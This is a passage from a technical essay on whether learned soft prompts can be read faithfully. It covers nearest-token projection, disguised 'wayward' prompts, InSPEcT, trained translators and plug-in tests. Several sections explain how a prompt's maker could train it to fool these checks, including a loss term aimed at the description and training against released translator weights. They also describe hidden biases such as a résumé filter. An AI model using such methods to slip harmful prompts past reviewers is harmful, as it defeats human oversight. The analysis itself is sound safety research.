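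The proposition is stated for "any metric", which isn't quite right. The proof holds for Euclidean distance, but it fails for the metric that sets the distance between any two different points to 1, because the ball of radius one half around c then contains only c.

A more relevant gap is that the paper defines the nearest word as the one with the highest dot product, which isn't a distance. Suppose three words have the one-number embeddings 1, 2 and 3. A positive prompt vector has its highest dot product with 3 and a negative one with 1, so no vector reads as the word at 2. With longer embeddings, the same is true of any word whose embedding lies strictly inside the convex hull of the other words' embeddings, which is the shape they enclose.

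This hardly matters in practice. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched the output layers of 150 models, which pick tokens by dot product, for words that can never be picked. They found none in the 7 language models and a few in 13 of the 143 translation models, mostly rare or garbled tokens. GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so the question is nearly the same for its input embeddings.

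The conclusion of Proposition 1 still holds for any word whose dot product with some vector is strictly higher than every other word's. That word also has the highest dot product with all vectors close enough to that one, and with any positive multiple of it.

The dot product creates another mismatch, because a word's embedding may project to a different word with a longer embedding. Training pulls the prompt toward its target by Euclidean distance, so the dot product could in principle give the wrong reading. Overlaps of 94% to 98% on four tasks suggest that this rarely happened.

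Proposition 2 extends the claim to a projection rule drawn uniformly at random from all possible rules, but its proof fails. Khashabi and colleagues argue that there are as many two-element sets of vectors as one-element sets, so both collections must have the same probability, which is zero. They apply the same reasoning to larger finite sets. But collections of the same size can have different probabilities. The interval from 0 to 1 has as many points as the interval from 0 to 2, yet a uniform draw from the longer interval lands in the shorter one half the time. The paper also doesn't define a uniform draw from all subsets of a space, and there is no standard definition.

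A different argument supports the conclusion for one reading of "random". If the rule assigns each vector to a word by an independent roll of a die, every word gets infinitely many vectors with probability 1. But nobody would use such a rule to read a prompt, because it would give neighbouring vectors unrelated words. The experiments don't depend on it.

### Different behaviour beside the same word

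The other step in the explanation is that the model need not treat all the vectors in the ball alike. If it did, having many of them there would be harmless.

Suppose a vocabulary has words at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a model computes the probability of answering "yes" as sigmoid(50 × second coordinate). The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

| Prompt vector | Nearest word | Probability of "yes" |
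|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | 0.993 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.500 |
| (1, −0.1) | (1, 0) | 0.007 |

Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and dot product all map the three vectors to the same word. The factor of 50 is what makes the two outer probabilities so different. If it were 1, they would be about 0.525 and 0.475, and the shared reading would do little harm. So Proposition 1 alone doesn't establish waywardness, because the model must also be sensitive to small movements around a word.

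Khashabi and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to depth, because a prompt enters before the first layer and every later layer can amplify a small difference at the input. They cite the results for larger models as support, but larger GPT-2 models have embeddings with more dimensions as well as more layers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of embedding size.

The number of coordinates in an embedding could by itself largely explain how a prompt can perform one task and read as another. For example, a function might add up the 1,280 coordinates of a GPT-2 Large embedding, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. Shifting every coordinate by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the vector a distance of only 0.36 but changes the output by 12.8. Moving the vector the same distance in a random direction would typically change the output by about 0.36.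 Training moves the vectors in the directions that affect the output, so it can change behaviour a great deal while hardly moving them.

The toy case has a real counterpart that arose from ordinary training. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* describes four prompts of ten vectors each, trained to make a small Qwen model add or multiply lists of one-digit or two-digit numbers. They gave exactly the right answer 86% to 100% of the time. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.82. The addition and multiplication prompts therefore have identical projections, even though no one tried to disguise them.

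This makes closeness to words a poor measure of faithfulness. One of Patel and colleagues' three measures of faithfulness is the average squared distance between the prompt's vectors and their nearest word embeddings, with a smaller distance meaning a more faithful reading. Khashabi and colleagues' extra term reduces the same distance, so a wayward prompt would score well, and more effort to disguise it would improve its score. Patel and colleagues' other two measures would expose the mismatch, because they compare the model's outputs or its task performance under the prompt and under its projection.

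### How much a projection leaves out

A prompt of 14 vectors for GPT-2 Large has 14 × 1,280 = 17,920 numbers. Its projection is a choice of 14 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which can carry at most

14 × log₂(50,257) ≈ 219 bits

If each number in the prompt takes 16 bits, the prompt takes 286,720 bits, about 1,300 times as many as its projection. On average, around 2^286,500 different prompts share each projection.

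Many of those prompts will behave almost identically, since the last few digits of a number seldom matter. But text compression experiments suggest that a vector can determine far more of a model's behaviour than one word can. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes training a single input vector so that a frozen model reproduces a whole text from it. This worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, whereas projecting the vector would yield only one token.

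*Progressive Cramming* (2026) revisits the method and suggests that the vectors may work by "brittle steering", for instance by capturing the model's attention, and may not hold information that the model can use flexibly. A vector that makes a model recite 1,568 tokens might therefore be unable to hold 1,568 tokens of instructions. In either case, a reviewer could not predict the output from one word.

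However, 219 bits would be enough for many safety purposes. The rule "Reject anyone over fifty", for example, fits easily into 14 tokens. Projection fails to reveal such a rule because the nearest-word lookup records only which ball each vector is in, while the behaviour may depend on where in the ball it is.

### Misleading prompts exist, but are they typical?

Kongsomjit and colleagues cite the waywardness paper as showing that projections are "often misleading". Its experiments can't support "often". They show that someone who looks for a misleading prompt for a given task and text can usually find one, but they don't measure how common such prompts are when no one is trying to produce them.

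Measuring how often projection misleads would require training many prompts in the usual way and comparing each one's projection with what the prompt does. No such survey seems to exist, and the available evidence points mostly to uninformative readings. The musical symbol, for example, would not reassure a reviewer. Khashabi and colleagues say that ordinary prompts project to "seemingly irrelevant" tokens. Lester and colleagues found words related to the task in some ordinary prompts, but no readable sentences.

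There is also some evidence that the nearest tokens of ordinary prompts have an effect of their own. In its object-detection experiments, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* replaced each trained vector with its nearest token. The tokens did better than no prompt on six of eight data sets, where they kept about a third of the gain from training, and worse than no prompt on the other two. Across all eight, they kept about a quarter of the gain. These figures are rough because they come from single runs. The tokens stayed close to the blank space from which training had started, and a person would have learned little by reading them.

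If ordinary learned prompts seldom project to sentences, a fluent projection is a reason to question the prompt. When a prompt projects to a clear, polite instruction, somebody most likely put that text there, either by training the prompt toward it or by starting the training from it. The reviewer should treat the text as the maker's description of the prompt, which may be true but needs checking.

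A developer can produce a misleading prompt without adding a distance term or intending to deceive anyone, simply because of where training starts. Suppose they start from the embeddings of "rank these applicants by merit" and train on past hiring decisions that were biased. If the vectors stay near their starting words, the projection will still be that sentence, even though the prompt has also learned the bias.

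I know of no experiment that has tested exactly this, but its parts are realistic.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes trials that started from the tokens of a task description. In the six recent models from the previous section, most vectors were still closest to their starting token after ordinary training.

Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam (2024) found something similar in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control* when they deliberately varied the starting point. They trained prompts of 20 vectors for Llama 3.2 1B, starting from several distributions. The starting distribution strongly affected where the vectors ended up, and some stayed far from anything the model normally processes, yet the prompts all performed about equally well. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affected how far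 the vectors moved. They judged positions from two-dimensional plots and didn't project the vectors to words. Still, if good prompts lie near almost any starting point, a projection may depend more on the developer's settings than on the task.

### Objections to the experiments

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even its largest version is small by current standards. The trend with model size suggests that prompts are easier to disguise in larger models, but that trend comes from one task and one family of models. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the original experiment on a current language model. The closest evidence is the GPT-OSS prompt for mathematics in the previous section, which shows that a recent model can also behave very differently with prompts that lie right beside the same words.

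An instruction that contradicts the task may be harder to override than random words. On all five tasks Khashabi and colleagues tested, accuracy fell more when the target was an instruction (2.2% on average) than when it was a random sentence (0.6%). The instructions and random sentences had similar average lengths, so the meaning of the instructions may have interfered, even with GPT-2. The interference could be much stronger in a model trained to obey instructions. The prompt's maker could avoid most of it by choosing a harmless text that is compatible with the real task.

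All five tasks also ask the model to choose among two to six labels, which might be easier to get from a misleading prompt than longer or more varied output. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) went beyond classification in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*. They trained 4,800 new word embeddings for 40 visual concepts, using models that generate images, find objects in them or classify them. Each embedding started from an existing word and stayed within a set distance of it. One embedding was closest to "cat" but made the image generator draw a vase. Embeddings near unrelated words worked about as well as those near related ones, which matches the result of the control with true task descriptions.

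Trabucco and colleagues compare these embeddings to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image's pixels make a classifier mislabel it. One vector was enough, whereas Khashabi and colleagues struggled with four, so the minimum prompt length may depend on the task and the model. But the text encoders in these systems process short captions and don't follow instructions, so the experiments don't test current chatbots either.

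Another objection is that every wayward prompt started from its target text, so training only had to keep the projection there, which is easier than moving it there from somewhere else. This matters for claims about ordinary prompts, but not for claims about a hostile maker, who can choose any starting point. Starting from the target text also doesn't seem to have made the wayward prompts look better by weakening the ordinary prompts they were compared with. Khashabi and colleagues report no meaningful difference in accuracy between ordinary prompts that start from the target text and ones that start from random common words.

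The experiments also didn't include a harmful prompt or a hidden exception. The disguise in the résumé scenario might be easier to create than the ones Khashabi and colleagues tested, since the text would match nearly everything the prompt does. Their prompts with true descriptions resemble that scenario, but nobody trained them to treat one group differently.

These gaps are little reassurance for a platform that accepts prompts from strangers. Bailey and colleagues warn that attackers could use uninterpretable prompts to manipulate a deployed model, and a false projection would make such a prompt look safe. Disguising a prompt took six minutes of computing on GPT-2 Large, and an attacker needs the disguise to work only once. For a company that reads only its own prompts, deliberate disguise is less of a concern than projections that mostly repeat the starting text.

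Khashabi and colleagues leave open whether some other method could read prompts faithfully. Part of their explanation applies to any method that returns a short text, because such a method must give the same text to many different prompts. But a method that runs the model on the prompt, instead of grouping prompts by the position of their vectors, could in principle give the same description only to prompts that behave alike.

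## Having a model describe the prompt in sentences

A model can run a learned prompt and generate a description of it in ordinary language. Ramati and colleagues get these descriptions without any training, by copying the model's hidden states into a different text and letting the model continue it. Kongsomjit and colleagues train a copy of the model to translate learned prompts into instructions. Both methods often name the right task, and the copying method has also revealed an unwanted shortcut in prompts that nobody had tampered with.

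### Copying hidden states into another text

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turned this copying technique, called patching, into a general tool for reading hidden states. The method runs a model on one text and saves the hidden state at one position and layer. It then runs the model on a host text, such as "The capital of X is", and replaces the hidden state for X with the saved vector. If the vector came from the name of a country, the model may complete the sentence with that country's capital. The second run doesn't include the original text, so anything specific to that text has to come from the saved vector.

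In one experiment, researchers saved the hidden states for the last word of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. Given hidden states from the lowest layers, the model described Great Britain, then the Great Depression. It described Alexander only when given hidden states from higher layers.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the model can add information after the copying. For example, it can produce "Paris" from a vector that represents France, even if the vector doesn't contain "Paris". Similarly, if a learned prompt's hidden states suggest only films, the model might still describe the prompt as "classify the sentiment of a film review", because that is a common task involving films.

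Ramati and colleagues call their version for learned prompts InSPEcT. It has four steps.

1. Run the model on the learned prompt alone and save the hidden state of each of its n vectors at one layer, the source layer.
2. Write a host text with a few example task descriptions, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". End it with n placeholders, each just the letter x.
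3. Run the model on the host text and, at a chosen target layer, replace the hidden states of the placeholders with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text.

If the model treats the copied states as another task description, it should continue with a description in the same format. For a 14-vector prompt trained on the film-review task SST-2, the model generated "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". For a 56-vector prompt trained on news stories, it generated "Sports? Technology? Business? World?"

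Running the prompt without an input loses no information, because these models process text from left to right, so the hidden states at the prompt's positions are the same whatever follows. Copying from a single layer does lose information, because in normal use the model processes the text after the prompt using the prompt's hidden states at every layer.

### Descriptions improve with the prompts

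Ramati and colleagues used the same five classification tasks as the waywardness experiments. They worked with LLaMA2-7B-Chat and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and later added a model with 70 billion weights. For each task they trained twelve prompts, with three random starts at each of four lengths (7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors). They also saved copies of each prompt during training, so they could compare its descriptions before and after it became good at its task. They generated descriptions of each saved copy using three host texts, each with different examples.

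Each description got two scores. The Class Rate is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description, so a description of a sentiment prompt that includes "positive" but not "negative" gets 0.5. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the description shares with the closest of eight to ten correct descriptions, ignoring common words such as "the".

The best descriptions contained every label and had a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9. For each task and prompt length on LLaMA2, both scores rose with the prompt's accuracy. Longer prompts also got better descriptions. The other two models showed similar trends, except that scores dropped slightly among the most accurate prompts. Ramati and colleagues attribute this drop to the seven-vector prompts.

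The rise in scores as the prompts became more accurate is better evidence that the model was reading them than the best scores are. A model that only guessed common classification tasks would score about as well on a barely trained prompt as on a finished one. The model and host texts were the same for both, so the improvement must come from what training changed in the vectors.

The examples in the host text could still supply some of the content. To check this, Ramati and colleagues tried an empty host text and a string of "Lorem ipsum" filler. With no examples in the host text, the model responded to a news prompt that had 95% accuracy by listing World, Business, Technology, Entertainment and Sports, followed by Fashion, Travel and Gadgets. From an SST-2 prompt, it described a reviewer who seemed very positive about a movie, though no example had suggested films. These outputs were selected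 from various pairs of layers, so they show that the content can come from the prompt but not how often it does.

The scores overstate how accurate the descriptions are. Ramati and colleagues list "(Learning Objective 1)" among the "accurate" descriptions for the task of separating subjective from objective sentences, presumably because it contains the word "objective". They asked four graduate students to rate 218 descriptions from 1 to 4. The ratings correlated with ROUGE-1 at 0.66, which is reasonable for an automatic score. But of the 36 descriptions with a ROUGE-1 above 0.8, half got a 2 and only four got the top rating.

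The results on SST-5, which grades reviews from "terrible" to "great", are harder to interpret. These prompts reached only 50% to 60% accuracy, and their descriptions often listed just "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that the prompts hadn't learned the two extreme grades. The data partly supports this, since the model labelled 50.1% of the "terrible" reviews "bad". But it labelled another 43.1% of them "terrible", so the description omitted a label that the model used often. If a description can omit such a common label, then its not mentioning a rare effect is very little evidence that the prompt doesn't have that effect.

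They left TREC, the question-sorting task, out of the results because both accuracy and description quality were low. Those low scores fit the trend, but omitting them removes the method's clearest failure from the averages. Kongsomjit and colleagues later trained TREC prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. InSPEcT recovered 16% of the labels, and one of its descriptions gave 6 as the final answer. Their own translator recovered 83%, so TREC prompts can contain the labels even when InSPEcT fails to extract them.

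### Shortcuts in prompts trained on SNLI

Naming a prompt's task is of limited use for safety, because people who download a prompt have usually been told its task. Ramati and colleagues also tested whether descriptions could expose unwanted behavior that a prompt had learned in training. They used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label).

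SNLI has well-known flaws that let a model guess the label from single words. Negation, for example, is more common in some classes than in others. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, measured such links with z-statistics. For a word that occurs in n examples, of which a share p have a given label, a z-statistic for three equally likely labels is

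z = (p − 1/3) / √( (1/3 × 2/3) / n )

If 450 of 1,000 examples containing some word were labelled "entailment", z would be about 7.8, far more than chance would produce. z also grows with the number of examples containing the word, so the words at the top of such a list tend to be common.

Ramati and colleagues trained ten 14-vector prompts on SNLI from different random starts and saved each one over eight passes through the data. In the host text, they replaced the example tasks with a direct question about which features are used to classify each label. They then counted how often three groups of words appeared in the model's answers:

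- the five words per label with the strongest spurious correlations in Wu and colleagues' list
- the ten most frequent words in the answers themselves
- ten words drawn at random from the answers

They compared each count with the count for the same prompt before training. The spuriously correlated words became more frequent from early in training, while the other two groups became slightly less frequent.

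The next step was to check the answers against behaviour. For each saved prompt and each word, Ramati and colleagues took the examples that contain the word and calculated

predictive bias = % the model assigns to the linked label − % that truly have that label

In the paper's example, the word "outside" is linked to "entailment". If 65% of the examples with "outside" are truly entailments and the model labels 70% of them that way, the bias is 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive when the answers contained a biased word and centred on zero when they didn't. A sign test gave a probability of about 3 in 100 billion that chance alone would produce such a difference.

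This result comes closer than any other published one to what a safety reviewer wants from a reading. Nobody had deliberately planted the shortcuts in the prompts, yet the descriptions contained signs of them, and those signs coincided with a measurable fault in the model's predictions. Ju and colleagues' word mixtures had also led to a fault, but only in one task, and it took a hunch to get from the mixtures to the fault.

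There is reason for caution about how much the experiment shows, because words such as "outside" are common in SNLI, which began as a collection of photo captions. Any prompt trained on SNLI, biased or not, might make the model more likely to produce caption vocabulary. The two comparison groups don't rule this out, because Ramati and colleagues took both from the model's answers. A better comparison would use words that are equally common in SNLI but have no link to a label.

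The association with predictions is harder to explain away, but it has a similar weakness. The words could become more frequent and the bias stronger during training without the two being closely related. A common word might also be more likely both to appear in the answers and to attract biased predictions. And if a prompt makes the model choose "entailment" too often in general, every word linked to that label will seem to have an effect. Comparing the ten prompts with each other at the same stage of training, one word at a time, would address most of these problems.

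The tiny probability also overstates the evidence. Ten prompts, eight stages and up to fifteen words give as many as 1,200 combinations, but copies of the same prompt from successive stages are very similar, and there are only ten independent training runs.

Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that the feature named in the description causes the predictions. Ramati and colleagues say a causal analysis is still missing, and suggest editing a description, turning it back into a learned prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A simpler experiment would be to train prompts on Wu and colleagues' version of SNLI, which has many of the spurious correlations removed. If those prompts made fewer biased predictions and their descriptions contained fewer of the biased words, the case for causation would be considerably stronger.

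A correlation can be useful to a reviewer even without a causal explanation, if it is strong enough to pick out the right prompts for testing. To judge whether it is, the reviewer needs the detection and false-alarm rates, which a significance test does not provide.

The researchers also knew which words to count. A reviewer who didn't would have no reason to be alarmed by a description that mentioned "outside". In the résumé example, the description might mention hobbies or postcodes, and the reviewer would have to work out that these stand in for membership of a minority group. That would still be a much better starting point than a projection that begins with "London".

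### Training a translator

InSPEcT relies on whatever ability a model already has to describe a learned prompt. Kongsomjit and colleagues try to teach this ability directly by training a model on thousands of learned prompts paired with correct descriptions.

To get so many prompts, they created 5,500 small classification tasks. For each task, a language model generated five related labels, such as "star, comet, galaxy, planet, nebula", and 100 sentences per label. They then trained a separate 20-vector Llama prompt for each task. The prompts averaged 73.7% accuracy on held-out sentences, compared with 20% for guessing.

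The translator is a second copy of the same Llama model. Its input is the 20 vectors, and its training target is the list of five labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained it with LoRA, a method that learns small additions to a model's weights, on 90% of the prompts and tested it on the remaining 550. On the new tasks and the five older ones, it recovered these shares of the labels:

| Task | Translator | InSPEcT |
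|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Subj | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AGNews | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TREC | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 550 new classification tasks | 0.80 | 0 |

The choice of layers may explain why InSPEcT scored zero on the new tasks after doing well on three of the older ones. Its output depends heavily on the source and target layers, and most choices give nonsense. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 possible layers for each, so there are 1,024 pairs to try. Kongsomjit and colleagues estimate that a full search takes 25 minutes per task. For the older tasks, their total of about two hours implies that they searched separately for each one. For the new tasks, they picked the one pair that worked best on a subset of the training prompts and used it throughout, but it didn't work at all on the test prompts.

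This problem is harder for a reviewer, because picking the best of 1,024 descriptions requires knowing the right answer. Suppose each description had a 1% chance of containing "positive" and "negative" by accident. If the descriptions were independent, the chance that at least one would contain both words is 1 − 0.99^1,024, or more than 99.99%. Someone who already believed that a prompt was for sentiment could almost always find a description that agreed. The trend with accuracy in Ramati and colleagues' results partly addresses this objection, but a reviewer with a single finished prompt has no such trend to check.

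The translator needs no search, and training it took about three days, including training the prompts. However, it tends to list too many words. For a prompt with the labels "drum, piano, violin, flute, guitar", it produced all five but added "harp", "cello" and "banjo". Its average F1 score, which penalises extra words, was 0.68. Together with a recall of 0.80, this implies that around four in ten of the listed words were wrong. The translator evidently identifies the subject and then adds related words. That is harmless with musical instruments, but a reviewer couldn't tell whether an alarming word in such a list came from the prompt or was added by the translator because it usually goes with the others.

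Its performance also depends a good deal on the training tasks. An earlier translator, trained on tasks whose five labels were unrelated, recovered only 33% of the TREC labels and 40% of the SST-5 labels. A translator is most reliable on prompts that resemble its training prompts, and a prompt with a hidden harmful exception doesn't resemble any of them.

Kongsomjit and colleagues found that the translator often described inaccurate prompts well, which they think contradicts the trend Ramati and colleagues found. One prompt, which had to sort sentences into "pity", "empathy", "compassion", "mercy" and "sorrow", was right only 41% of the time, yet the translator named all five labels and no others. But the two findings are compatible. Ramati and colleagues compared prompts for the same task at different stages of training, where low accuracy means that the prompt hasn't learned much yet. Even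 a well-trained prompt can have low accuracy when the task is as difficult as telling pity from compassion.

### From lists of labels to full instructions

A list of labels gives little detail, so Kongsomjit and colleagues also trained a general translator. They used Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions, and kept 539 tasks for training and 96 for testing. The tasks include summarising, translating and writing questions. They trained the translator to produce each task's written instruction.

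It was much less accurate than the classification translator. Its descriptions scored 0.238 against the true instructions on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.143 for InSPEcT. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Kongsomjit and colleagues also ranked the 96 true instructions by how close they were in meaning to each description. For one version of the translator, the correct instruction ranked above 77% of the others on average, where chance would give 50%. About 22 instructions for other tasks therefore matched the description better.

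More data would probably help, since a collection of 539 tasks is tiny by language-model standards. The corresponding figure was 66% with 12% of the training tasks and 70% with all of them, and Kongsomjit and colleagues improved it further by adding paraphrases of the instructions.

### Using the description in place of the prompt

Kongsomjit and colleagues also ran a plug-in test on the general translator's descriptions, using ROUGE-L to compare the model's answers with the correct ones. The descriptions scored about 0.22, compared with about 0.7 for the learned prompts.

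The true written instructions scored only 0.236 in the same kind of test, which suggests that even a perfect translation would have recovered only about a third of the learned prompts' score. The comparison is rough because that figure comes from the training tasks. The descriptions' low score therefore may not mean that they leave out two thirds of what the prompts do.

Output format probably accounts for much of the difference. Suppose the expected answer is "Yes" and the model correctly replies with a ten-word sentence that begins with "Yes". The reply contains the whole expected answer (recall 1), but only one of its ten words matches (precision 0.1), so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.18. Training on 450 examples gives a learned prompt ample opportunity to encode the one-word format, which a typed instruction often doesn't specify.

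Ramati and colleagues tried the same thing with three of InSPEcT's descriptions, though they say that it isn't what the method is for.

| Task | Accuracy with learned prompt | Accuracy with description | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 95% | 8.4% | 25% |
| SST-2 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Subj | 96% | 62% | 50% |

The AGNews description was "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment", which includes all four labels and would get a full Class Rate. Accuracy far below guessing suggests that the model often didn't answer with a label at all, probably because a list of topics contains no instruction.

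Format affects these scores so much that they are a poor guide to whether a description is faithful. A correct description can score badly, and the difference in score between a correct description and a poor one may be small. For classification tasks, limiting the model to the allowed labels and recording the one to which it assigns the highest probability would remove most of the problem.

A good score can also make a reading seem more successful than it is. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a vision-language model puts its own learned prompts into words. With the learned vectors in place, the model describes the objects being detected in each training image, then condenses these descriptions into one instruction. When given only these instructions, without the learned vectors, the model detected objects as well as it did with instructions from the best automated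 prompt search in the comparison.

However, when the researchers repeated the procedure without the learned vectors, the instructions were almost as good. The learned prompts added only 0.3 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the researchers say that differences below about one point on a single data set should count as ties. So nearly all of the useful content came from the images and from what the model already knew. A reviewer who saw only the fluent instruction and its good score would have wrongly attributed that content to the learned prompt.

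Every method that generates descriptions needs a control of this kind. InSPEcT's comparison with untrained prompts is one example. The equivalent for a translator would be to feed it random vectors or a barely trained prompt and see how convincing an instruction it produces.

### Fluent mistakes

InSPEcT's failures are usually easy to see, and a reviewer would discard both of the following descriptions. It described the musical-instruments prompt as identifying whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text, which is one of the examples from the host text. It described a prompt about types of medicine as a link to a website with a free grammar tool.

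The translator's wrong descriptions read just like its correct ones. It described one sentiment prompt, in clear and confident English, as a prompt for sorting invitations and retweets. Another prompt was for judging whether one event could plausibly result from another. The translator got the labels and the idea of plausibility right but described the events as explanations for a "plot hole or inconsistency", which has nothing to do with the task.

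This happens because the translator is trained to produce the most probable instruction given the vectors, and all its training targets are complete, well-formed instructions. When the vectors are hard to interpret, it produces a typical instruction instead of leaving a gap or a question mark. Because the training tasks are ordinary language exercises, that instruction will nearly always be harmless. This is a serious bias for a safety check, since a harmful prompt that the translator can't interpret will tend to get a reassuring description.

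Anyone who ran the prompt on a few sentences would notice the retweet mistake, because they would see the labels for sentiment. A partly correct description is more dangerous. The translator described a prompt for separating subjective from objective sentences as if it dealt with food reviews. A careful customer who tested the prompt on ten food reviews would probably find that it sorted them into subjective and objective as promised. The test would then appear to confirm the whole description, including the part about food that the translator made up.

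### What the task is, and how the prompt does it

Kongsomjit and colleagues point out that their translator learns what a prompt's task is, not how the prompt solves it. They had no way to get true descriptions of what the vectors do, so they used descriptions of the tasks instead. They expect such a description to be true of the prompt, though perhaps incomplete.

Suppose the training collection contained two prompts for ranking résumés, one fair and one biased by its training data, both paired with the same target, an instruction to rank applicants by merit. The translator would get a lower loss by ignoring the differences between the two prompts' vectors. More training pairs of this kind would help it identify tasks but would not help it find the bias.

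Two of their real-world examples show the same limit. They trained one prompt to spot fake hotel reviews and another to tell human essays from machine-written ones. The descriptions identified both tasks correctly, but neither mentioned any of the clues the prompt uses to decide. Knowing that the essay prompt separates "Original" from "Generated" texts would not help a school find out whether it penalises students who write in a second language.

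The translator may be able to extract more from a prompt than it includes in its description. When Kongsomjit and colleagues made it begin with the words "First, I should", its vague description of an algebra task became a detailed one about factoring quadratic equations. They take this to mean that it understood the prompt and left the details out as a matter of style. On the 550 new classification tasks, a similar opening raised the share of labels that the general translator named from 1.16% to 2.62%, still far below the 80% named by the translator trained for such tasks. A longer description also has more room for invented details.

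InSPEcT is the cruder method, but it has the advantage of not being trained toward any particular kind of answer. Ramati and colleagues could therefore ask which features decided the label instead of what the task was, and this is how they found the SNLI shortcuts. A translator could be trained for the same purpose, but developers would have to plant known exceptions in some of the training prompts and include each exception in the target description. Training would then reward the translator for reporting exceptions, although it might learn to find only the kinds that developers had thought of.

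### Prompts made to mislead the description

Neither Ramati and colleagues nor Kongsomjit and colleagues tested their method on wayward prompts. Every prompt they describe came from ordinary training.

InSPEcT might well work on the prompts that Khashabi and colleagues made. Their training constrained only the input vectors to stay near the words of the false text, so the hidden states several layers up could still reflect the real task. The translator, however, takes the input vectors directly, and it began as a model that reads ordinary words. If the vectors lie very close to the words of an unrelated instruction, it might simply repeat that instruction. Training a few hundred wayward prompts for a Llama model and running both methods on them would settle the question and be inexpensive.

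A hostile maker could also aim the extra term in the loss at the description:

ℓ″(P) = ℓ(P) − γ × log( probability of the harmless description, given P )

where γ is again the weight on the disguise. Backpropagation works through the translator just as it does through the frozen model, because the translator is also a language model with vectors as its input. It works through InSPEcT's copying step too. Kongsomjit and colleagues have released their translator's weights, so the maker would have an exact copy of the check to train against.

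Such training might not succeed, since the prompt would have to have the intended effect on two models at once, or on the same model in two situations. A reviewer could make the training harder by keeping the host text and the pair of layers secret, or by using several translators trained on different tasks. But only a small fraction of the 1,024 layer pairs give readable descriptions, so a maker could train against most of those at once.

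## Testing whether a reading explains the behaviour

A reviewer can test a reading by comparing what the model does under the learned prompt with what it does under the reading, because the wording alone doesn't show whether the reading is true. Patel and colleagues define three measures for such comparisons. Hewitt and colleagues developed the plug-in test, which replaces the learned vectors with the reading, and used it on a model's descriptions of its own learned words. Some texts that did well in that test would mislead anyone who read them.

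### Three measures that can disagree

Patel and colleagues wrote their measures for projections, though the second and third work for any text.

distance = average over the prompt's vectors p of D( e(y), p )², where y is the token nearest to p

output difference = average over output positions and vocabulary entries of (score with prompt − score with reading)²

performance difference = | task performance with prompt − task performance with reading |

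The scores in the second measure are logits, the numbers a model converts into next-token probabilities. Patel and colleagues report no values for any of the three, so seeing how the measures behave requires other people's prompts.

Khashabi and colleagues' wayward prompts lie close to the text they project to, but that text would presumably perform badly as a prompt because it is for a different task. The GPT-OSS mathematics prompt shows the same conflict between distance and performance, although it was not disguised. Its vectors lay almost exactly on the tokens they started from, yet those tokens had almost none of the prompt's effect.

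The output difference also has problems. It gives every vocabulary entry equal weight, so a changed answer may barely affect it. Suppose a model with 50,000 tokens gives "yes" a logit of 5 and "no" a logit of 3 under the prompt, and the reverse under the reading, with all other logits unchanged. The answer has flipped, but the difference is only (4 + 4) / 50,000, or 0.00016. Adding 3 to every logit, on the other hand, would change no probabilities but would give a difference of 9. Comparing probabilities avoids both problems. A standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 when all the logits shift together, and about 1.5 for the flipped answer if no other token has much probability.

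Equal performance doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. If a prompt and its reading each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly but never get the same question wrong, their performance difference is zero, but they disagree on a fifth of the questions.

### Replacing a learned word with its description

The plug-in test compares performance, or some other measure of behaviour, on a scale that makes different behaviours comparable:

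share of the gap closed = (score with reading − ordinary score) / (score of training examples − ordinary score)

Hewitt and colleagues applied it to seven words they had added, one at a time, to Gemma-3-4B-IT. They trained each word on 2,100 examples built from 700 questions. Each example paired an answer that showed the wanted behaviour with one of the model's ordinary answers, and training made the first more likely relative to the second. The tests used 100 other questions.

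They then asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and, separately, gave it a twelve-item questionnaire about the word's meaning. The items asked Gemma to describe such answers, say what tone it would use, or write an instruction that would cause the behaviour. Gemma also answered nearly identical questions without the new word. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed both sets of answers into one instruction. The table gives the share of the gap that each text closed.

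| Behaviour | Learned word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Overuse of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
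| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

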